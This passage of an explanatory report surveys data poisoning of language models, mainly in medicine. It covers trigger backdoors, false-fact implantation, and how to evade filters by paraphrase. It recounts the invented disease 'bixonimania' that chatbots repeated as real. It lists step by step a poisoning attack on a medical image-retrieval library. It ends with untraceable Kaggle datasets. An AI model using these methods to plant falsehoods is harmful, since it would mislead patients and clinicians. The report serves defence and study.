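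Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase poisoned pages, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia. The last column below combines their survival rates with the 0.13% estimate.

| Planted material | Survives rewriting | Random pages to try for 250 survivors |
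|---|---|---|
| Claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% | 280,000 |
| Trigger phrase for harmful answers | 6.7% | 2.8 million |
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% | 15 million |

Rewriting would therefore defend well against the gibberish attack but poorly against false facts. A paraphrasing program removes odd text but keeps the meaning, so a false medical claim in fluent English would remain. Rewriting could even make such a claim harder to catch by removing signs of its origin, such as the tone of an anonymous comment.

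### What planted comments did to models

Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted exchanges that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. In one, a user asked which vaccine to choose for fewer side effects, and the answer was Pfizer. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the exchanges made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the training tokens. The researchers then tested each model on pairs of new sentences that differed only in which company they favoured, and measured how often it gave the higher probability to the sentence that agreed with the planted exchanges.

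Clean models favoured the attacker's company in 52% to 55% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected of a model with no preference. With 0.1% poisoned data, the figure was between 71% and 74% at every model size. With 0.001%, it rose by 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model and by 11.2 in the largest.

Every model learned from about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share gave the largest model 20 times as much poison as the smallest. Matching runs by the amount of poison instead gives a different picture:

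| Poison tokens | Model | Share of training text | Rise in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 points |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |

At around 270,000 and 2.7 million poisoned tokens, a tenfold difference in their share of the training data changed the result by less than two points. The runs with 500,000 to 600,000 poisoned tokens differed more, and the larger share had the larger effect. The comparison is rough because model size also varied, but it suggests that the number of poisoned tokens mattered more than their share. One likely reason is that ordinary web text rarely includes comparisons of Citroën and Renault on rough roads, so extra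 clean text did little to contradict the planted claims.

The researchers then instruction-tuned the models, which means fine-tuning them on examples of requests and suitable replies, all unpoisoned. At the 0.1% dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the original effect, while the two largest kept under 15%. At the 0.001% dose, the largest model kept about 20%. The effect in the largest model disappeared when the planted text had no labels marking question and answer, which an ordinary comment would also lack.

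This is encouraging, but the test had only 20 sentence pairs for each pair of companies, which is too few to reliably measure the effects of 1 to 3 points that remained in the larger models. The test also measured a general leaning towards a company, and a model might lose such a leaning in tuning and still keep a specific false fact.

### False facts have to compete

Clean documents almost never contain an attacker's trigger, so adding more of them gives the model no examples of what should normally follow it. A false fact usually has true statements against it. Suppose a corpus contains F false statements and T true ones on some point. A model that simply reproduced these frequencies would give the false answer with probability:

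F / (F + T)

T is close to zero for a trigger, so the fraction stays near 1 however large the corpus becomes. For a well-known fact, T grows with the corpus, so the attacker has to increase F as well. On this account, unrelated text makes no difference, because only the share of statements about that particular fact matters.

Real models do not follow the formula exactly. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested models on problems that appeared once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one, for which the formula predicts an even split. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer 59% of the weight, though smaller models did no better than chance. When the errors followed a learnable pattern, wrong answers as a group could gain slightly more weight than the correct one. Random typing errors may therefore partly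 cancel out, unlike a single falsehood that a forger repeats consistently.

Tian and Rizoiu tested this more directly. For two small models, they kept 465 true statements about each country's capital and added false ones. The models preferred the false capital in 54.5% of direct tests with 500 false statements per fact and in all of them with 1,000, which is close to a majority vote. However, under a different training recipe, 128 false statements per fact were enough to change nearly every answer in three larger models, so the balance point varies.

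Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) report a similar pattern in *Layer of Truth*. They continued training models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text that only restated a set of facts, truly or falsely. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% the figure was 27% to 33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55%. Because the total amount of training was fixed, a larger share of false statements also meant a larger number of them, so the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects. But when every statement was false, a shift toward the false answers was already visible after about a twelfth of the training. The models in the 50% runs saw several times that many false statements and still usually avoided the false answer, which suggests that the true statements counteracted the false ones.

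*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack through user feedback, the ratings that developers use to adjust a model's answers. The attack planted false news headlines, and its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model's answers agreed with the false headlines 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poison. The ordinary ratings presumably did not mention the headlines, so they diluted the false claims without contradicting them, and the formula would also predict little effect from adding more ordinary ratings.

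Implanting a false fact can take far more than 250 documents, even when little of the new data contradicts it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained existing models on synthetic documents that presented a false claim as true. Implanting a claim usually took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and implausible claims needed more. The false documents had to overcome the truth these models had already learned in pretraining. Repeating a smaller set of documents many times worked well for plausible claims, so an attacker may not need thousands of different texts unless the developer removes duplicates.

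Damage to a model's general quality does seem to follow the share of the whole corpus. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text when part of their training text was corrupted. They fitted the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, to a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training text, and C and a are constants that depend on the model's size and stage of training. The researchers prove that a is usually 2 if training responds smoothly to poison. In that case, cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers. They suggest this is because language contains many rare but informative examples, and a training process that stays sensitive to these also stays sensitive to poison.

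### Common and rare medical topics

If true statements in a corpus protect against false ones, common medical topics should be safer than rare ones. Consider a hypothetical corpus with 100,000 pages that give the correct dose of a common diabetes drug and 50 that give the correct dose of a drug for a rare disease. At the survival rates above, an attacker would have to post about 2.5 million website comments to match the true pages about the diabetes drug, but only about 1,300 to match those about the rare-disease drug. A newly approved drug would be similarly exposed until more people had written about it, and false claims about an invented disease would have no true descriptions to compete with.

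Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, found such a difference outside medicine. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on articles that were accurate except for one altered detail, such as a date, place or name. They used ten pairs of topics, each matching a well-known subject with an obscure one from the same field, such as the chip makers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor. After 200 poisoned samples, errors about the altered details rose by 34.9 percentage points for well-known subjects and 53.6 points for obscure ones. The gap remained when they mixed in up to 99 parts of unrelated clean text for each poisoned part. Scores on general tests again barely moved, falling by less than two points.

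Churina and colleagues found the reverse. The model's preference moved further towards the false answer for common, concrete facts than for specialised ones. Different measures may explain part of the disagreement. Peng and colleagues counted wrong answers, while Churina and colleagues measured the change in how strongly the model preferred one answer, and a preference that starts strong can weaken more. The evidence that rare topics are at greater risk is therefore only suggestive, and neither study tested a model used in medicine.

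Language matters in the same way as rarity. Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker can more easily dominate web content in a language with few pages. In such a language, few pages might contradict a false claim about a common illness, even if English pages contradict it thousands of times.

Rare topics are at least easier to inspect, because there is less to read. A clinician with access to the corpus could check all 50 pages about the rare drug in a few days and count how many support each version of the dose. She would still need some idea of which topics to check.

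Developers can also keep poisoned comments out of the training data. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments during text extraction, filtering them separately, or comparing different crawls of the same page to find recently added text. A medical corpus built only from guidelines and journal articles would avoid website comments, but its developers would still have to watch for forged or fraudulent articles. One bad article could also have more influence in a small corpus, which contains fewer statements on each topic.

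### People who poison web data on purpose

At least one group is openly trying to corrupt AI training data. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reports that a project called Poison Fountain spreads pages that probably contain code with hard-to-detect errors, in the hope that AI companies will train on them. Citing The Register, it says that five people are involved, some of them employees of major American AI companies. They took the idea largely from the 250-document study.

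That study gives their plan limited support because it showed that a few documents can attach a behaviour to a trigger that appears nowhere else, while faulty code without a trigger has to compete with a great deal of working code. The results of Halder and colleagues suggest that general damage to a model depends on the poisoned share of the corpus, which five people would struggle to raise noticeably. They might do better with an obscure programming language, for the same reason that rare medical topics may be easier to poison.

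*Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post by Schneier, quotes the case of a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. Despite the post's title, this speed suggests that the chatbots retrieved the page when answering, since developers do not normally collect a page, train a model on it and release the model within a day. The journalist needed only one page because nobody else had written about the subject, and inspecting the chatbots' training data would probably not have revealed it.

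## An invented disease that chatbots described as real

In early 2024, a team at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden invented an eye condition called bixonimania, published false information about it and checked whether chatbots would repeat it. The condition supposedly gave people sore, pink eyelids after too much blue light from screens. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, the medical researcher who led the team, explains the idea in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, a May 2026 interview in Scientific American. She wanted to show her students, most of them in medicine or psychology, how a chatbot could turn a loose mention on the web into a disease.

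### Two blog posts and two preprints

The team wrote two posts on the blogging site Medium, starting in mid-March, and two papers for Preprints.org, a server that publishes papers before peer review. Osmanovic Thunström expected Common Crawl to collect the posts. She gave the papers' authors a university because she believed universities rank highly as sources, but she did not expect the preprints to get into a language model. The server received *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024) on 15 April, approved it on 25 April and put it online the next day. *Bixonimania* (2024) followed on 6 May.

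Anyone who read either paper carefully would have known it was a hoax. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* describes software that detects the condition with 92% accuracy, "an impressive feat as this entire paper is made up". *Bixonimania* describes a trial on "made-up individuals", some of them with skin types Q and Z, on a scale that runs from I to VI. Both papers credit funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery", and the lead author's name translates as "lying loser". A reader who knew some physics would also have noticed that both papers define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red.

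Software filters like those Graf and colleagues tested would probably pass a fluent paper with headings, p-values and references. This format may even make language models more likely to repeat a false claim. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on the nursing site Nurse.org, cites a study in which 20 language models elaborated on false information more often when it looked like a clinical paper or discharge note than when it looked like a social media post.

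### What the chatbots answered

The first known chatbot answers about bixonimania date from April 2024. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* quotes them from a report in *Nature*. Microsoft's Copilot said that "Bixonimania is indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that it "is a condition caused by excessive exposure to blue light". ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some of these answers were responses to questions that named bixonimania, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

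According to the Nurse.org article, Gemini also advised people to see an ophthalmologist, and the search chatbot Perplexity told one user that 90,000 people worldwide had the disorder. That number probably came from the April preprint, which gives a rate of 1 in 90,000. Perplexity may have misread the rate, or it may have applied it to the world's 8.1 billion people, which also gives 90,000.

When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It named the invented disease, bixonimania, only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. The false diagnosis could still do some harm, because the April preprint claims that doctors often mistake bixonimania for conjunctivitis, which can need treatment.

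No one knows how often chatbots gave such answers. The Nurse.org headline says that ChatGPT diagnosed the disease "to thousands", but the article gives no count. Smithsonian magazine reports that ChatGPT might still have suggested bixonimania in 2025. After *Nature* published its report in April 2026, several chatbots began to give corrected answers. By then, a chatbot that searched for the word could find news articles explaining the hoax.

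### From a preprint into a journal

In November 2024, the disease appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes (periorbital melanosis, or POM) at a hospital in northern India. They found that patients with more severe discolouration spent more time at screens. In discussing why, they called bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited the May preprint. The rest of the article doesn't depend on that sentence, but someone who saw the claim there could cite a journal article instead of a preprint full of jokes.

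Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible for later answers, but it cannot explain the answers from April 2024, seven months before the article came out.

The journal's editor retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publication. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), gives the reason as "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease", and adds that the authors disagree with the decision. The server withdrew the May preprint on 10 April 2026, shortly after the *Nature* report, when the preprint had been online for 23 months. Its notice, *Withdrawn*, cites "fabricated and non-authentic content". The server has since taken down the April preprint too.

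Cleaning a training corpus with a list of retracted papers would not have removed the *Cureus* article before the end of March 2026. The retraction notice does not contain the word "bixonimania", so a model trained on the notice would not learn from it which disease was fictitious.

### Learned in training or found by search

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show how training data shapes a model, and she says most of that data comes from Common Crawl. In the same interview, she mentions that chatbots also take in live information from the internet. The experiment did not separate the effect of training data from that of live information.

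Search is a much more likely source of the April 2024 answers than training data, as it was for the hot-dog ranking, because the first blog post was at most six weeks old and the April preprint had been online for at most four days. The 2025 answers could have come from search, training data, or both.

A chatbot could also have made up its answer. Asked whether blue light causes bixonimania, a model that had never encountered the word might agree and invent some details. This could explain some of the answers to questions that already contained the name, but not why a chatbot produced the name itself when a user described only symptoms.

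The following tests would help to tell a learned falsehood from a retrieved one.

| Test | If the model learned it | If the chatbot retrieved it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off web search and ask again | It still describes the disease | It doesn't know the word, or guesses |
| Use a model whose training text ends before March 2024 | It does not know the disease | It describes the disease when search is on |
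| Remove the false pages from the web | The answer stays the same until someone retrains the model | The answer changes once the search index updates |
| Search the training corpus for the word | The word is there | The word may be absent |

A tester should also ask about a second invented disease that nobody has published anything about. If the model describes that one just as confidently, it is making up its answer, and its description of bixonimania is weak evidence that it learned anything about bixonimania. Details such as the 1 in 90,000 rate can show which document an answer came from, but not whether the model was trained on that document or retrieved it just before answering.

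Outsiders can run the first two tests on many chatbots, if the developer lets them switch search off and publishes the date the training text ends. They can run the last test only on a fully open model. That test would be easy for this claim, because "bixonimania" occurs in no honest text from before the hoax and a simple word search would find every mention. A false dose for a real drug would be much harder to find this way.

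If a model learned about the disease in training, its developer has to remove the false text and retrain, or fine-tune the model to correct it. Deleting the preprint would not change copies of the model that people had already downloaded. If a chatbot retrieved a page about the disease, cleaning the training corpus would not help, but the operator can block the page to keep the disease out of the next answer.

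### Why bixonimania was an easy case

No true statements exist to contradict a false claim about an invented word, so even one page should be enough for the claim to prevail. The same applies to search, because until 2026 a search for "bixonimania" could return only the team's own pages and, later, the article that had cited them.

The hoax was less effective on questions about symptoms, where the invented disease ranked last, behind conjunctivitis and allergies. This difference is informal evidence that competing information protects a model from false claims. The hoax is therefore little guide to how easily someone could get a chatbot to say that a common drug is safe in pregnancy, and is more relevant to rare diseases and new drugs.

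### Poisoning what a medical system retrieves

A hospital's system may retrieve only from its own library, not the web. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (May 2026) shows how an attacker could corrupt such a library, though retrieval sometimes remained helpful even after poisoning. In the systems tested, the library holds medical images paired with texts. When a user submits an X-ray, the search software finds the most similar stored image and gives the model its paired text.

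The attacker doesn't know what users will ask, so the poisoned entries have to suit as many questions as possible:

1. The attacker obtains a sample of the library, for example by querying the system many times, and sorts the images into 40 groups of similar ones.
2. For each group, the attacker takes one image and alters its pixels, none by more than about 6% of the brightness range, until the search software places it near the centre of the group. A doctor would see the same X-ray as before.
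3. GPT-5 rewrites the text that belongs to the image so that it is wrong but believable. It might turn "massive" into "moderate", viral pneumonia into fluid on the lungs, or an immediate CT scan into a follow-up in six months.
4. The attacker adds the 40 altered pairs to the library, where they make up less than 1% of the entries.

The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, which were current in 2025. Performance fell by an average of 8.78% compared with a clean library. The paper doesn't specify whether this is a relative fall or one in percentage points. The drops on the individual tests average about 9 points, or 16% of the clean score, so percentage points seem more likely.

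For questions with fixed answers, the study rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. For example, GPT-4o scored 67% without retrieval on one set of true-or-false questions, which means it answered about 84% of them correctly.

The effect of poisoning varied greatly between questions, which the average doesn't show. On one set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, GPT-5 scored 75 without retrieval and 81 with the clean library. With the poisoned library it scored 70 or 72, depending on the search software, which was worse than using no retrieval. On the questions where the software fetched a poisoned entry, GPT-5 scored 44. Those questions may have been harder than the rest, which would exaggerate the effect, but most of the harm evidently falls on the minority of patients whose images match a poisoned one.

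Filters didn't stop the attack. The researchers tried removing unusual images and texts, as well as pairs whose image and text seemed mismatched, but the search software fetched the poisoned entries about as often as before. A radiologist who compared an altered report with its image might do better, since the image still shows the original findings.

The attack requires adding entries to the library, which a stranger normally cannot do, but anyone can put up a web page for a chatbot to find.

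### Whether retrieval is the more pressing risk

In *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, an editorial also published in *Cureus*, Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) argue that for systems already in use, the risk at the moment of answering is "often more pressing than data poisoning". They are referring to instructions that someone hides in a web page or clinical note and that the model then follows. A planted fact instead changes what the model treats as true.

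Their argument applies fairly well to planted facts. Someone planting a falsehood in training data has to get past filters and wait months for the next model, with little idea of whether the attempt will work. Someone who targets search can publish a page, ask a chatbot about it the same week and rewrite the page if the answer is not what they wanted. One page may be enough, and it can affect every chatbot that searches the web, whatever its training data.

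Retrieved falsehoods are easier to trace than learned ones, which come with no source, because a chatbot can show the page it used and a user can open it. Training also affects how well a model resists bad documents. In the image study, researchers rewrote their reports subtly because models tend to use what they already know to correct blatant medical errors. A model that had learned false medicine would presumably be worse at this. Good documents don't reliably correct a poisoned model either, as Alber and colleagues found with PubMed abstracts.

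The greater risk therefore depends on the system. For a consumer chatbot with open web search, planted pages seem more urgent because they cost little to publish and have already misled chatbots. For a hospital model that runs offline with a small set of checked guidelines, the training data matters more, especially the fine-tuning data.

### What a curated corpus would have kept out

A medical corpus restricted to clinical guidelines would probably have excluded bixonimania. One restricted to peer-reviewed articles would have kept out the blog posts and preprints but let in the *Cureus* article, which is in PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's free archive of full papers. To catch the error, its curators would have had to notice one sentence in a long discussion section. Checking the references would also have exposed it, since the title of the cited preprint ends in "an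 RCT with an r-BS design". Few curators could check every reference in millions of articles, but software could flag statements that rest on a single preprint for a person to review.

Checking claims against a knowledge graph would have helped less, because a newly described real disease would also be missing from the graph.

A model trained on a perfect corpus would still have been vulnerable to the hoax once it could search the web. The word "bixonimania" would not have appeared in its training data, so it would have had no information to contradict the preprint. Strict curation could make this slightly worse today, because the clearest explanations that bixonimania is fake are in magazines and news reports, which a corpus of guidelines and journal articles would leave out.

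The sources available to the search need their own rules. Patil and colleagues recommend provenance checks on retrieved content. Such a check could have shown that no reviewer had approved the preprints and that their authors' university did not exist. It would have found much less wrong with the *Cureus* article, whose authors work at a real hospital. An operator can also limit the search to an approved library and remove documents as journals retract them. Hospitals can require this of the systems they buy, but they do not control what general-purpose chatbots retrieve. Patil and colleagues point out that most medical use of language models is by patients who ask those chatbots directly.

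## Stroke and diabetes datasets that nobody could trace

Scientists have built medical models for years on two popular datasets on stroke and diabetes, but nobody has explained where the data came from. The researchers who invented bixonimania, by contrast, eventually explained what they had done.

The stroke and diabetes datasets are both on Kaggle, a Google-owned site where anyone can upload data for others to practise on. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that Kaggle has more than 550,000 datasets and 28 million users. Both datasets are tables in which each row supposedly describes one patient. Researchers have used them to build clinical prediction models, which use details such as body mass index (BMI) and smoking to estimate a person's chance of having or developing a disease. Such models are usually much smaller than language models,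 but false data can corrupt them too.

### What the provenance check asked

Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, checked the two datasets against nine items from TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist of what researchers should report about a clinical prediction model. The parts of TRIPOD+AI that concern data ask for details such as:

- the source of the records, for example a trial, a disease registry or routine care, and the reason for using it
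- the dates when collection began and ended
- the number, type and location of the hospitals or clinics
- the rules for which patients to include
- how and when staff measured each item, such as BMI
- how doctors established the outcome, for example whether a scan confirmed the stroke
- how the researchers checked the data and dealt with missing values

Both datasets scored 0 out of 9, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university where Gibson is a doctoral student. Gibson and colleagues found no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected.

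These details affect what a model learns. Without dates, for instance, a user can't tell whether a stroke happened before or after the other measurements. If the stroke came first, some patients may have quit smoking because of it, and a model trained on their records would overestimate the risk for former smokers in general.

An uploader could invent answers to all nine items, but they would have to name a place and a time, and anyone could then ask the hospital whether it supplied the records.

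### Duplicated patients and missing gaps

The data also looked wrong. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that they contained thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values.

Two real patients can have identical rows by coincidence. The number of matching pairs to expect is:

expected matches = n(n − 1)/2 × p

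n is the number of patients, and p is the chance that two patients picked at random match in every column. A hypothetical table of 100,000 patients contains about 5 billion pairs. If it records laboratory results to several digits, p might be one in a billion, and about five pairs would match. If it holds only rounded values and yes-or-no answers, p might be one in a million, and about 5,000 pairs would match without any fraud. So duplicates are a stronger warning sign when the measurements are precise, though they can also come from a clerical error, such as exporting the same records twice.

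Whatever their cause, duplicates can make a model look better than it is. Researchers often train on 80% of the rows and test on the other 20%. If a row in the test set has a duplicate, the duplicate has about an 80% chance of being in the training set, so the model may have memorised the answer.

The lack of missing values is suspicious because real medical records have gaps. Doctors order a test when they have a reason to, and they may never weigh a patient who comes in with an earache. *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets*, a guide for clinical researchers, warns that data from routine care may contain inconsistent variables, measurements taken at different times and unexplained blanks. Even if staff filled in each of ten columns for 95% of patients, only about 60% of the rows would be complete (0.95^10), assuming the gaps were independent.

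This too may be innocent, since someone may have deleted the incomplete rows or filled in the blanks before uploading the file. Both are common in data preparation, but users need to know about them, because patients with complete records tend to be those whom doctors had reason to test.

Neither sign proves that anyone invented the patients. Gibson and colleagues conclude that the authenticity of the datasets could not be verified and that nobody should use them to inform research or practice. This is sensible, because whoever wants to treat others based on these records should have to show that the patients exist.

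### From a practice file to the clinic

Gibson and colleagues found 125 published studies from 32 countries that built prediction models from the two datasets. The Medical Republic reports that 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations. Most of the studies had no ethics statement.

Three of the models had evidence of use in clinical practice, which seems to come from the articles themselves. According to Retraction Watch, one article said that a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another that its model had successfully diagnosed a stroke, and another that its authors were deploying theirs in a local heart clinic. The number of patients the models assessed is unknown, and nobody has identified a patient who was harmed. Another model appears in a medical device patent owned by Caltech and the University of Southern California. Researchers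 built a further 11 into tools for computers or phones, and two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online in mid-2026. No policy document cited any of the studies.

Some authors said where the stroke data came from, but they disagreed, so most of the accounts must be wrong. Two articles mentioned clinics in Bangladesh, and others named clinical volunteers, the World Health Organization or electronic records from the consultancy McKinsey. At least one preprint that attributed the data to McKinsey also stated that it followed the TRIPOD guidelines, so a claim of compliance is unreliable until somebody checks it.

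The studies are also cited in 86 review articles, whose readers are even less likely to look at the original data. Adrian Barnett, a statistician at QUT and one of the study's authors, calls this "a kind of laundering effect". A review can also make the evidence look broader than it is. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, for example, counted ten articles that used Kaggle data, three that used electronic health records and two that used disease registries. If several of the ten used the same file, their agreement is not independent evidence. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of AI for kidney disease, avoids this mistake by recording which studies reuse the same data, so that repeated tests on one dataset do not count as replications.

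Language models could pick up the same errors, including claims about stroke risk based on patients who may not exist. A training corpus restricted to peer-reviewed articles would probably still include many of the 125 studies and the 86 reviews, just as it would include the *Cureus* article that mentioned bixonimania.

### Retractions and Kaggle's reply

By July 2026, journals had retracted seven articles that used the two datasets, about 6% of the total. Gibson and Barnett want every article that used the datasets to carry an expression of concern, which is a public warning that a paper may be unreliable. Springer Nature and MDPI had each published 11 of the articles, and Elsevier had published nine. Springer Nature and MDPI told Retraction Watch that they were investigating, and Elsevier said that it would.

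One team defended its paper in *Scientific Reports* by citing 25 other articles that had used the same data. The journal retracted the paper in April because the authors could not provide information about the data's provenance or accuracy. In a preprint from early July, researchers similarly justified their choice of the stroke dataset by noting that more than 100 research articles had used it. They took that figure from the QUT team's warning about the dataset.

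Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it relies on its users to report where data came from. It said synthetic data, which a program generates, was "entirely legitimate" on the site but was for benchmarking and development, "not as primary evidence for medical research or decision-making". It said the two datasets would stay because they did not violate its terms.

Kaggle's distinction is reasonable. A student comparing two algorithms can learn something from invented patients, and a file made for that purpose deceives nobody if it is labelled as synthetic. But these two datasets had no clear label, and Kaggle rewards popular uploads with rankings and badges whether or not the data is real. When Gibson reported the problem, a representative said Kaggle was working on better ways to highlight synthetic data, and added that it was "unclear what response you are looking for".

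A collection of photographs on Kaggle shows how little this system catches. It supposedly contained 1,024 images of "different patients" with drooping faces, and another paper in *Scientific Reports* used it to train a model to detect strokes. Barnett and Gibson found pictures of Sylvester Stallone, George Clooney and Angelina Jolie in the collection, some of them several times. Many other images showed people with Bell's palsy, a different condition that also makes one side of the face droop.

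Barnett told Kaggle that the collection was "scientific nonsense", but it stayed online. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that he then matched four of the photographs to an old article in a Canadian dental journal, and that Kaggle removed the collection after the journal complained. Several of the photographs appear to show a child whose family had agreed only to their use in the article.

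The removal protects the people in the photographs but does little to warn researchers. The page now shows an unexplained error message, and anyone who downloaded the images still has them. The removal also makes studies that used the images harder to check. According to the retraction notice for the *Scientific Reports* paper, the data "can no longer be verified through its original source". It would be better to block the download and leave a page that states what was wrong.

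Publishers can act faster if they start from a dataset and find every paper that used it. Springer Nature did this with another Kaggle collection, of children's faces, identifying 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters for retraction and alerting other publishers. Medical Brief reports that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers then put expressions of concern on 25 articles. Dominy's *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* proposes enforcing provenance records, which would stop such data before anyone publishes a paper on it.

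### Copies of public medical images

Even genuine data can lose its provenance when people copy it. Most medical image datasets used to be proprietary. As more became public, users uploaded copies to Kaggle and to Hugging Face, a similar site for AI models and data. Researchers who compared such datasets in 2024 found copies that had lost their documentation. They concluded that these sites did not meet the recommended standards for sharing, documenting and evaluating data.

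Without documentation, people who use a copy of a dataset may not know which images belong to the same patient, what the licence allows or whether the original team has since corrected a label. Someone who merges two copies with different names might also think the merged dataset has twice as many patients as it does.

Jiménez-Sánchez (2025) describes one response, a public website that links imaging datasets to later research about them. This helps with faults discovered after a dataset's release, such as shortcuts, where a model learns to recognise something that tends to accompany a disease rather than the disease itself. A user who found the dataset through a copy would still need its original name to look it up.

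Well-known datasets also lack some of these records. *VIDS* (2026) proposes a standard of 22 requirements for medical imaging datasets, five of them on provenance, and scores four popular datasets against it. The table gives the scores, with half points for partial compliance.

| Dataset | Contents | Provenance (out of 5) | Total (out of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIDC-IDRI | 1,018 chest CT scans | 1 | 6 |
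| BraTS | Brain MRI scans of tumours | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| CheXpert | 224,316 chest X-rays | 0 | 4.5 |
| Medical Segmentation Decathlon | 2,633 training cases for ten tasks | 0 | 6.5 |

CheXpert and the stroke dataset both scored 0, but CheXpert's origin is known. Stanford University released it, and its researchers published a paper on how they made it, so a user with doubts knows whom to ask. The low scores mainly show that older datasets do not meet a new standard, which is to be expected when the standard's developers did the scoring. The scores still matter for copies, because a record stored with the images is more likely to survive copying than one in a separate paper.

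A broader group of 33 experts drew up TRAM-AI, a 14-item checklist published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2026. Yesil (2026) reports in *New Checklist Finds Public Imaging Datasets Often Unusable* that ten public datasets had 90% compliance for using a trusted repository, for removing patients' identities and for recording which images belong to which patient. Only 30% had standard labels for dividing the data into training and test sets, and only 10% had an automated way to check that the files were intact.

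With ten datasets, 10% is a single dataset, so we can infer little from these figures about the thousands of others online. "Unusable" is also too strong for most of these faults, since a competent team that knows which images belong to which patient can divide the data itself. A dataset could also meet all the requirements Yesil describes even if its diagnoses were wrong.

The American radiology society RSNA runs a free catalogue called ATLAS, where researchers and developers describe their imaging datasets and models in a standard format. It had more than 230 entries by March 2026. Like Kaggle, it depends on people describing their own work, but the standard format at least makes missing information easy to see.

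### Inspectable but not inspected

Anyone could have found the faults in the stroke and diabetes data, since counting duplicate rows takes one line of code and recognising Sylvester Stallone takes no training. Authors, peer reviewers and review writers all had access to the files, but Graham Walker, a founder of the medical calculator site MDCalc, wrote that "each layer assumed the previous one had done the work". Each new paper that used the data also made it look more trustworthy to the next team.

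Publishing a dataset does not ensure that anyone checks it. Somebody needs a reason to do the work, and researchers who want to publish quickly have an incentive to skip it. Gibson found the problem while looking for data for his doctorate, when he tried to find out where the files had come from and could not.

He could pursue the question only because the files were public. He and his colleagues could count the duplicates, and they could find the affected studies because the papers named their datasets. With a private dataset, they would have had to ask the owner for access, and they might never have learned that there was a problem.

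But openness also helped the data spread. Collecting medical records is slow and expensive, as Gibson told The Medical Republic, so free data is attractive. The public files supported 125 papers, whereas a team that invented patients and kept the file private would probably have misled the readers of only a few. Whether openness did more good than harm here depends on how many of those studies journals correct, and they have corrected few so far.

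Two other cases from 2026 suggest that open data is safer when its creator is known. In *Our dataset does not contain EEG data*, Wolsink (2026) describes finding three papers that claimed to have tested EEG-based lie detection on a dataset she had helped to publish. The dataset contains no EEG, which is a recording of the brain's electrical activity. A decision to retract came three days after someone pointed this out in a public comment. In the other case, a journal asked the psychologist Dorothy Bishop to review a paper, and she recognized from the abstract that it used brain scans she had published four years earlier. Retraction Watch's *When open data are misused* (2026) presents the paper as a misuse of her data.

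In both cases the data was genuine, and the people who reused it were at fault. Each creator noticed the misuse because she knew what her files contained. Nobody has come forward as the source of the stroke and diabetes data, so nobody could object when authors attributed it to clinics in Bangladesh.

### Room for an attacker

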